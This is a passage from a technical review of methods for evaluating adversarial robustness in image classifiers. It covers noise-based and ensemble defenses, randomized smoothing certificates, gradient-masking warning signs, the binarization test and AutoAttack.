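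2. It attaches a simple linear classifier to many of the network's intermediate layers, so that each layer makes its own prediction. Attacks on the final layer had mostly left the earlier layers' predictions intact.
3. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. For each class it keeps the third-highest remaining score, so one fooled layer can't dominate.

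The best version combined three such models. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Attacks on the defense also produced changes that looked like the target class. This is common in robust networks and suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

The choice of definition probably affected these figures. The results table also gives accuracy after each of AutoAttack's two attacks in turn, and for CIFAR-100 this ends at 37.3% instead of 48.2%. For a simpler CIFAR-10 version without the second and third parts, it ends at 21.9% instead of 41.4%. The figures probably differ because AutoAttack counts an image as broken after one wrong answer, while the higher figures come from classifying the attacked images again with fresh randomness. Some images that failed during the attack would then get the right label.

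In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its published code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. They report the mean of ten runs.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
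| The same with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two attacks on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average made the largest single difference on CIFAR-10. The attackers optimized images against this simpler copy and then tested them on the real defense. Randomness was therefore only part of what hid the errors. Plots of the loss around a test image support this. Fixing the random draws removed most of the sharp spikes in the loss surface but left a large local minimum.

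An earlier version of the evaluation wrongly reported stronger results. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output, so the final changes could be up to ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, who co-invented the defense, found the bug. The corrected figures come from a separate program that reads the saved images and tests them against the original defense.

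If the ten runs used the same 100 clean images and drew their randomness independently, the spread in their accuracy means that many different images must fail some of the time. Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. It would be 3.1 if every image failed on 11% of draws, and zero if the same 11 images failed every time. A vote over several predictions should then be more accurate than a single prediction, and an attacker who can resubmit an image should succeed much more often than one limited to a single attempt.

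This evaluation didn't measure error under Gaussian noise either, and the original paper's main tables cover only clean and attacked images. But the defense's design suggests that it would pass a noise check, because it already adds noise to every image, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one description and 0.2 in another. If the second figure is right, adding test noise at $\sigma=0.1$ raises the total standard deviation at full resolution only from 0.2 to about 0.22. The smaller copies should be affected even less. Each pixel of the 4 by 4 copy is an average of 64 original pixels, which reduces the test noise there to about 0.013.

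Training on noisy inputs would by itself produce a low noise error, so a low error would not support a claim of 72%. It would be a false pass, as with noise-trained networks. Some robustness does seem to remain, though, since 11% is more than an ordinary network keeps.

### Repeated queries and fixed seeds

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that defenses should avoid randomness where possible. Their first reason is that randomness helps an attacker who needs only one mistake and can submit the same image many times. They call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a random classifier is right with probability $p$ on each try, it is right on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting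 the image doesn't help the attacker.

To measure the effect, they took a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise, classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. They compared using fresh noise for every vote with resetting the random seed so that every vote used the same noise. At every vote size they tried, including 100 copies, accuracy fell with repeated queries when the noise was fresh and stayed constant when it was fixed. The attacker only had to resubmit the test images, without any adversarial changes.

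Fixing the seed has a cost. Once an attacker has found an image that fails, it fails every time. Whether this makes the defense weaker overall depends on how much the randomness had been protecting it, which was the second thing Lucas and colleagues tested. They attacked random and fixed versions of three defenses with PGD:

- For voting over noisy copies, the two versions were equally robust once the vote included about five copies.
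- For a defense that adds noise and then adjusts the image with an energy-based model, a network that scores how plausible an image is, the results were almost identical.
- DiffPure had 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three were enough to match the original.

Lucas's team concluded that these defenses owe their robustness mainly to deterministic mechanisms. The DiffPure result is weak evidence for this, because 88% is far above the roughly 46% that DiffPure keeps under attacks with full gradients. When Liu and others ran stronger attacks on a similar purifier, the attacker gained far more from knowing the noise added during removal than from knowing the noise added at the start. Lucas's team describe that initial noise as the only random part of DiffPure, so their fixed version may have left the most important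 noise random.

Fixing the seed simplifies the noise check because it turns a randomized defense into an ordinary classifier with one error set, so the original definition of noise error applies. Repeating the measurement with several seeds shows how much the result depends on the draw. Averaged over seeds, the noise error equals the single-draw error of the randomized defense.

### Noise-based defenses in 2026

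*DIGN* adds Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.1$ to each image and makes one random prediction without a vote. To build it, Ye, Wang and Zhou freeze the weights of an adversarially trained network and insert small trainable modules before the activations. They train these modules on attacked images with added noise. In the full version, the noisy image also passes 50 times through a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while keeping its edges.

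The evaluation scores predictions differently for the two attacks. For PGD, it fixes each attacked image, classifies it with 16 fresh draws and reports the mean accuracy, which is one minus the single-draw error. For AutoAttack, it uses the program's own running count. On CIFAR-10, the full defense scored 82.3% on clean images, 79.6% under PGD and 76.1% under AutoAttack. The different scoring may account for some of the gap between the two attacks.

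One of their comparisons works as a small noise check. They trained another network with the same modules and noise, but with all its weights trained jointly from scratch. Both networks receive every image with noise at $\sigma=0.1$, so their errors on "clean" images are errors under a single draw of noise. The accuracies below are for the versions without the filter.

| CIFAR-10 network | Error in noise at $\sigma=0.1$ | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
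|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 15.8% | 46.0% |
| Frozen network with trained modules | 17.0% | 70.0% |

The second network is 24 percentage points more accurate under attack but makes slightly more mistakes on noisy images. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that recognizing noisy images and resisting attack are separate goals. But the attack may have done worse against the second network because that network's gradients were harder to average.

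Their own measurements make this a serious concern. For each of 100 images, they computed gradients for 32 draws of noise and compared the directions. The average cosine between two gradients was 0.51 for joint training and 0.001 for the second network. If the gradients are about equally long, the part they have in common makes up only about 0.1% of their squared length. When an attacker averages $K$ gradients, the random part's squared length shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. After 20 gradients, it is still about

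$$\frac{1-0.001}{20\times0.001}\approx 50$$

times that of the common part. The two become equal at about 1,000 gradients, but the attacks averaged between 5 and 30 at each step. (An attack also gains information from step to step, so it is less blind than this suggests.) Accuracy without the filter was still falling as the averaging increased, from 74.9% with 5 gradients to 68.7% with 30.

Turning off the noise gives the same pattern as with Parametric Noise Injection. Without noise or filter, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.4%, lower than the 47.0% of the robust network it started from. Other results support the defense. With the noise and filter on, accuracy fell by less than one point when the attack averaged 30 gradients instead of 5. Accuracy was also 75.7% under the gradient-free Square attack, although Square estimated each score from only 20 random predictions. An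 attack on a version with fixed noise, or one that averages a thousand gradients, would be more informative than further tests of the same size.

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, add noise to one hidden layer. They measure how that layer's activations change when an image is attacked or corrupted, and give the noise the same covariance as those changes, so it is strongest in the directions in which the activations change most. They then retrain the later layers on clean images with this noise. Their main experiments use Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing.

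The reported accuracies are means over ten independently trained networks. They average over differences in training as well as the random draws, so they don't show how often a given network changes its answer on one image. Under a version of PGD at attack strength 0.10, noise with the full covariance gave 54% accuracy, compared with 26% for equally strong unstructured noise. Under the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, the advantage was much smaller and appeared only at the highest attack strengths. Some of the advantage under PGD may therefore come from making gradients less useful.

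They also found that noise modelled on the layer's response to Gaussian-noised images protected against PGD-type attacks about as well as noise modelled on the attacks themselves. It did slightly worse at low attack strength (69% against 72%) and slightly better at high strength (33% against 25%). This suggests that Gaussian noise and attacks move this layer's activations in similar directions, as one would expect if errors under noise and under attack have a common cause.

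### Randomized smoothing

In the defenses so far, noise makes errors harder to find, and a low noise error is at best indirect evidence of robustness. Randomized smoothing uses noise error to prove robustness. It starts from any base classifier $f$ and builds a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the label $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

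*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved on earlier guarantees for this method by proving the best possible one for the $L_2$ norm. The proof is easiest with only two outcomes, right and wrong.

Let $\mu$ be the base classifier's noise error at an image $x$, and suppose it is below one half, so that the vote is right. An attacker shifts the image by $\delta$. The noise is now centred on $x+\delta$, and a larger share of it may land on errors. How much larger? At any point $z$, the density of the shifted noise divided by that of the original noise is

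$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of the shift, and it grows with that distance. An error set that contains exactly a share $\mu$ of the original noise gains most from the shift if it occupies the points with the highest ratios. Those points are everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. (This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.) The boundary lies at a distance of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from $x$, and the shift brings the centre of the noise closer by $\|\delta\|_2$. For any error set, then, the new noise error is at most

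$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The vote stays right as long as this is below one half, which means that

$$\|\delta\|_2<-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With a noise error of 1% at $\sigma=0.25$, it is $0.25\times2.33\approx0.58$.

The formula for the certified radius is the same as the distance formula for a linear classifier. For a real network, the distance formula is only an estimate and fails if the boundary curves the wrong way. For the vote, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the vote is at least as robust with a boundary of any other shape. The proof needs no assumptions about the network or its training. For a two-class linear classifier, the vote and the base classifier are identical, and the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary.

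### Estimating the radius

Nobody can compute $\mu$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. Their program uses 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common label, then 100,000 new ones to calculate an upper limit on $\mu$ with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is not below one half, the program abstains. At the same observed error rate, more samples give a lower limit and a larger radius. With $\sigma=0.25$, 10 errors in 1,000 copies give a limit of about 2.4% and a radius of 0.49, while 1,000 errors in 100,000 copies give a limit of about 1.1% and a radius of 0.57.

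The certified radius is finite even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, because the upper limit on $\mu$ is then 0.007% rather than zero. This limit certifies a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

The next table gives results for 500 ImageNet test images. The third column, calculated from the formula, shows how low an image's noise error has to be.

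| Certified $L_2$ radius | Noise level $\sigma$ | Highest noise error allowed | Images certified and correct | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.3% | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.3% | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.13% | 12% | 44% |

(The paper also lists 19% at a radius of 2.0 with $\sigma=0.50$. This must be a misprint, since 100,000 samples can certify at most 1.9 at that noise level.)

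These radii are small in the $L_\infty$ norm. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an $L_2$ radius of 0.5 allows all of them to change at once by only about a third of 1/255 each. The theorem therefore gives almost no support to a claim about $L_\infty$ attacks at 4/255.

To get these results, Cohen's team trained the base classifier on images with the same noise they later used for certification. This would disqualify the evidence in a noise check, but it does no harm in smoothing because the proof uses only the noise error, not why it is low. An ordinary network would be a poor base, since smoothed classifiers tend to perform badly when the base classifier isn't robust to Gaussian noise (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025).

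### Why only the vote has the guarantee

A base network can have a noise error of only 1% on an image even if it mislabels the clean image and every point within an $L_2$ distance of 1 from it. Noise at $\sigma=0.25$ moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 13.9, so practically no noisy copy lands in that region. With a 1% noise error, the majority vote over noisy copies is right for every change smaller than 0.58, although the base network is wrong on all of those images. A low noise error therefore proves that the smoothed classifier is robust, but not that the base network is.

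Cohen and colleagues draw the same distinction between their work and that of Ford and colleagues. The noise check uses a network's error under noise to judge that network's robustness, while smoothing uses the error to build a different classifier. Someone who certifies the smoothed classifier's vote but deploys the base network without noise, perhaps because a hundred predictions per image take too long, has no guarantee.

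A single noisy prediction has only a limited guarantee. In the example with 1% noise error, an attacker who shifts the image by 0.4 can't overturn the vote. But the single-draw error may rise to

$$\Phi(-2.33+0.4/0.25)\approx 23\%$$

and with 20 separate queries at least one answer would almost certainly be wrong. Close to the edge of the certified radius, each draw may be wrong nearly half the time. A defense that makes one random prediction, as *DIGN* does, would need a bound on single-draw error instead of a certified vote.

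In practice, the program takes the vote over a finite number of noisy copies and abstains when the result is almost a tie. An attacker can look for changes to the image that cause this. Without any attack, the program abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

Lucas and colleagues point out that fixing the random seed removes the guarantee. The theorem concerns the probability over all possible noise, which fresh samples can estimate. An attacker who knows the 100 noise patterns in advance can look for a change that fools the network on just those patterns. In the PGD experiments, knowing the patterns gave the attacker no measurable advantage with five or more copies, but this result covers only one attack and is not a proof.

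### Diffusion denoisers for certification

Since a smoothed classifier is only as good as its base classifier's accuracy in noise, a better denoiser directly improves the guarantee. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and others proposed in 2020, places a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as the base:

$$f(x+\varepsilon)=f_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(\mathrm{denoise}(x+\varepsilon)\big)$$

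The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it still applies when the denoiser is added. In 2023, Carlini and others used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which builds its own base classifiers this way, the combination gave the best results of its time using off-the-shelf parts.

That method removes all the noise in one step of the diffusion model, while later ones use several. Every step must be run on every noisy copy of an image, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies and DiffPure's hundred steps would take 10 million runs of the diffusion model. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that adding denoising steps to smoothing improves accuracy and keeps the same guarantee. It also extends the theory to guided denoising, in which the process adapts to the image as it runs.

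These methods use nearly the same parts as DiffPure, but they classify by majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. Suppose DiffPure's denoiser and classifier mislabel an image in 1% of draws at its noise level of 0.17, with the noise added during denoising held fixed. If an attacker knows the starting noise, the isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies have a misclassified point within a distance of 0.40. If the attacker doesn't know it, the smoothing theorem guarantees that no change smaller than 0.40 can overturn the majority vote. The results differ because the attacker has to fool only one known draw in the first case, but most of the unknown draws in the second.

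## Other tests for hidden weakness

If an attack leaves a defended classifier with 60% accuracy, either the defense is strong or the attack is weak. To investigate which, an evaluator can measure the classifier's errors under random noise. Most other tests instead check whether the attack behaves as a working attack should.

### Five warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make an evaluator suspect masking:

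1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck where the loss is only locally highest.
2. A black-box attack, which sees only the classifier's outputs, succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which has full access. A white-box attacker could use any black-box method too, so the gradients must have been misleading.
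3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack missed. A working gradient attack should find them far more easily.
5. A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. Every change that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, which adds many more.

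An evaluator can use these signs without knowing the classifier's true robustness, because each one depends on how attack results compare with one another or with a known limit. But Athalye's team warned that the signs "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients". Parametric Noise Injection showed none of the five signs and still lost its advantage once attackers averaged the gradients.

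Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, give another example. Feature Scattering, a form of adversarial training, generally passes these tests, but its accuracy dropped significantly under their own attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 71.5% under a one-step attack, 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under a black-box attack. PGD reduced it to 61.5% at 16/255 and to zero with no limit. A sound defense would produce the same order, apart from the half-point difference between PGD and the black-box attack, which could be chance. But AutoAttack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 39.0%.

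Naseer's team blame label smoothing, which means training on labels that give some probability to the wrong classes, for hiding weakness from PGD. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks that started from large random changes, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. When they changed only the labels, giving the correct class 25% and each of the other nine about 8%, PGD left accuracy at about 75%. A noise check might not have exposed this network's weakness either, because the network may have been trained largely on noise. The random changes were up to six times the budget before the program clipped them back. If the attack step was the size of the budget, the random part alone determined the final value of about two pixels in three.

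The warning signs can also appear when a defense is sound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran the black-box Square attack and three gradient attacks on nine MNIST models. Square was the strongest attack on eight and tied for strongest on the ninth. One of the eight was proven to resist every attack within the budget on at least 93.32% of images. Its accuracy was 94.88% under the best gradient attack and 93.97% under Square, so the second warning sign was present even though its true robust accuracy could be at most 0.65 points below the Square result.

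Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, replaced this kind of judgment with six automatic checks, each paired with a repair. One check detects zero gradients, and its repair is BPDA. Another detects attacks that were still making progress when they stopped, and its repair is to run more steps. A third detects attacks that find an image the model misclassifies but return a later one that it classifies correctly. Pintor's team found this bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries.

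One of the six checks uses random noise to measure how much the loss varies, rather than to count errors. It makes 100 random changes, each of at most 0.001 in the $L_2$ norm. Noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ moves a CIFAR-10 image more than five thousand times as far. Pintor and co-authors also warn that a stronger attack may still succeed even when none of the checks has found a problem.

### Planting an error for the attack to find

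A more direct way to test an attack is to run it on a classifier with a known weakness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a classifier out of the defended one. They call this the binarization test, and for each test image it works as follows:

1. Sample random points well inside the attacker's budget around the image, and others exactly at its edge.
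2. Run all the points through the defended network, stopping before the last layer, and record the activations.
3. Train a new last layer with only two classes, one for the edge points and one for the inner points and the clean image. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier. Every edge point is now an error within the budget, so the attack should succeed.
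5. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries, to see how hard the task was.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The test leaves everything before the last layer in place, so anything there that obstructs the attack on the original model should also obstruct it in the test.

Zimmermann's team examined thirteen published defenses, all with $L_\infty$ claims, and the original evaluations of eleven failed. The evaluation of one of these eleven, a defense by Sarkar and others, scored 0.04. The evaluators had not frozen the network's batch normalization statistics, the averages it uses to rescale its activations, so the model kept changing during the attack. Freezing them and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0. The repaired attack also cut the defense's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

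When a defense includes a detector that rejects suspicious images, the attack has to pass two versions of the test. In one, the planted error must escape the detector, and in the other, it must set the detector off. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both. The original attack on a defense by Yang and others scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

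Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In the evaluation of a defense by Sen and others, the attack worked, but it pushed images away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the true label, so it corrected some of the classifier's mistakes. The test can't reveal this bug because the new classifier is right about every clean image, which makes the predicted and true labels the same. In the evaluation of Feature Scattering, the planted errors were too easy to find. Random sampling succeeded on more than 75% of images, and the researchers could not make the task harder.

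Unlike the noise experiment on ImageNet defenses, this study could compare weaker attacks with stronger ones, because each defense had been broken by a stronger attack. Nine of the thirteen stronger attacks passed the test. The other four failed, even though each had lowered the measured accuracy by at least 12 percentage points. A failing score therefore suggests that a better attack exists, but it doesn't show that the defense is weak.

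Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant weaknesses in the training data instead. They give 1% or 5% of the training images a plausible wrong label, train the defended network, and look for a small change to each of these images that restores the true label. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 1% of labels changed, they succeeded on 91.10% of the planted images that the network still gave the wrong label, compared with 36.82% for a conventional attack on ordinary images. They interpret the gap as evidence of a weakness that standard evaluation misses. But they chose images close to a boundary and pushed them towards the label that similar training images would support. They also searched with 20-step PGD, so masked gradients could make the planted images look safe.

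### AutoAttack as a screening tool

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square, uses random search. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds.

The two PGD versions differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which has a weakness that a defense can exploit by accident. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 changes none of its labels, but it can make the network so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The other version uses the difference of logits ratio. For true label $y$ and logits sorted so that $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$, its basic form is

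$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying every logit by the same number does not change this ratio. On one CIFAR-10 defense, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of the attack and 0% under the ratio version.

Using several different attacks also helps when gradients fail. On another CIFAR-10 defense, FAB did not fool the network on any image, while Square cut the network's accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Across 49 models without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13. An evaluator can also compare the results of the four attacks, and the second warning sign is Square reducing accuracy clearly more than the others.

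Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, its maintainers added automatic checks in 2021 for models on which the standard version may not be enough. Square, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, is not always a reliable backup. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that black-box attacks can be weak against randomized ensembles that mask their gradients. The defense with dummy classes did not mask its gradients, yet it kept twice as much accuracy under AutoAttack as under an attack designed against it.

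### What researchers use now

AutoAttack and comparisons between attacks are still the usual evidence that a defense does not rely on gradient masking. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a small module that weakens some activations in an adversarially trained network. They made the module differentiable specifically to avoid gradient masking. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

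| Network | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| Trained with the module, module off | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| Trained with the module, module on | 57.0% | 47.3% |

Turning the module on at test time adds eight percentage points under PGD but less than one under AutoAttack, so it seems mostly to make PGD less effective. The smaller gain from training with the module is more likely to be real.

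Other recent papers rely on one or two of the 2018 signs. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) argues that its defense's robustness is real because black-box attacks succeed about as often as gradient attacks, or less often. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), on classifiers for voting data, detected gradient masking from zero gradients and an attack whose success didn't rise steadily with the budget. The cause was rounding in networks with extremely high confidence, and a modified version of AutoAttack's ratio loss fixed it. Räber and colleagues found gradient masking in one of their image compressors when its robustness collapsed under black-box attacks and under BPDA with a better differentiable approximation.

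*DRIFT* (2025) checks whether the gradient is locally accurate. It compares the slope that the gradient predicts in ten random directions with the slope measured by moving the image slightly, and finds that they nearly agree. But a locally accurate gradient can still lead PGD to a local maximum, as it did with the logit-pairing methods.

Researchers have also tried to avoid running full attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) screens models before the attacks that need the most compute, using a score for how well the classes separate inside the network and a measure of whether an attack has converged. Talluri reports that the screen was right about masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of PGD on small Fashion-MNIST networks. The loss and the steadiness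 of the gradient looked similar for networks of very different robustness, so neither could replace measuring accuracy under attack. Bugs in the attacks also remain a problem, and Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that public libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code.

None of these papers uses noise error to look for masking, and it is not among the six automatic checks from 2021. The papers are a small sample from two busy years, but the noise check doesn't seem to have become a standard step. This is probably partly because AutoAttack gives an accuracy figure that fits directly into a results table, while a flat noise curve only gives a reason to doubt the defense. Researchers still measure noise error for other purposes, such as testing resistance to everyday corruptions and certifying smoothed classifiers.

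### How the tests compare

| Test | What it examines | Needs gradients? | Cost per image | When it wrongly casts doubt | When it wrongly reassures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise check | The model | No | About 60 forward passes per model | A robust network does badly in heavy noise | Noise training or a denoiser lowers the error |
| Five warning signs | The attack | Yes | Several attacks and 100,000 random draws | A black-box attack is slightly better on a robust network | All the attacks fail to a similar degree |
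| Binarization test | The attack | Only if the attack does | Training one small layer, plus the attack | The planted error is harder to find than real ones | The planted error is too easy, or the bug lies outside the attack |
| AutoAttack | The model | For three of its four attacks | Up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 forward passes | It counts one unlucky draw of a randomized defense as a break | The defense needs a tailored attack |
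| Adaptive attack | The model | Usually | Mostly the time to design it | The attack exceeds the budget or miscounts | A better attack exists |

When AutoAttack or an adaptive attack finds a misclassified image within the budget, anyone can confirm the error by running the classifier on that image. The other three tests can only give reasons for suspicion. The noise check is the only one of the five that involves no attack.

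### What noise error adds after an adaptive attack

If an adaptive attack has already broken a defense, low error under random noise can't make the defense's claim of robustness valid again. It may still show that the defense moved errors farther from the clean inputs, though not far enough, which could help someone improve it.

Noise error is more useful when the attack has failed, because flaws in the attack can't affect it. With Madry's MNIST network, for example, it would have cast doubt on the $L_2$ robustness that PGD wrongly suggested. How much it adds depends on the kind of defense. Suppose the failed attack leaves an evaluator 70% confident that a defense is sound, and that noise error falls sharply for 70% of sound defenses of this type but only 10% of broken ones. A sharp fall then raises the evaluator's confidence to

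$$\frac{0.7\times0.7}{0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.1}\approx 94\%$$

and no fall lowers it to about 44%. For a defense that trains on noise or removes it, the fall might occur in 90% of sound cases and 80% of broken ones. Seeing it would then raise confidence only from 70% to 72%. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

An evaluator can also build an attack from the noisy copies that a model misclassifies. Gilmer and colleagues averaged the misclassified noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image and got an adversarial example within the common $L_2$ budget of 0.5, without using gradients. In the half-space model, averaging about 35 errors with the same wrong label would be enough to get within 0.5 of this image. At the image's error rate of 1.7%, collecting that many errors would take roughly 2,000 noisy copies.

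If the same procedure works on a defended network that had withstood every attack on that image, the averaged image itself breaks the defense, and the evaluator no longer has to infer a weakness from the noise curve. If the network labels the averaged image correctly, the boundary around the original image probably isn't flat, and the error rate under noise is weaker evidence that the network misclassifies a nearby image.
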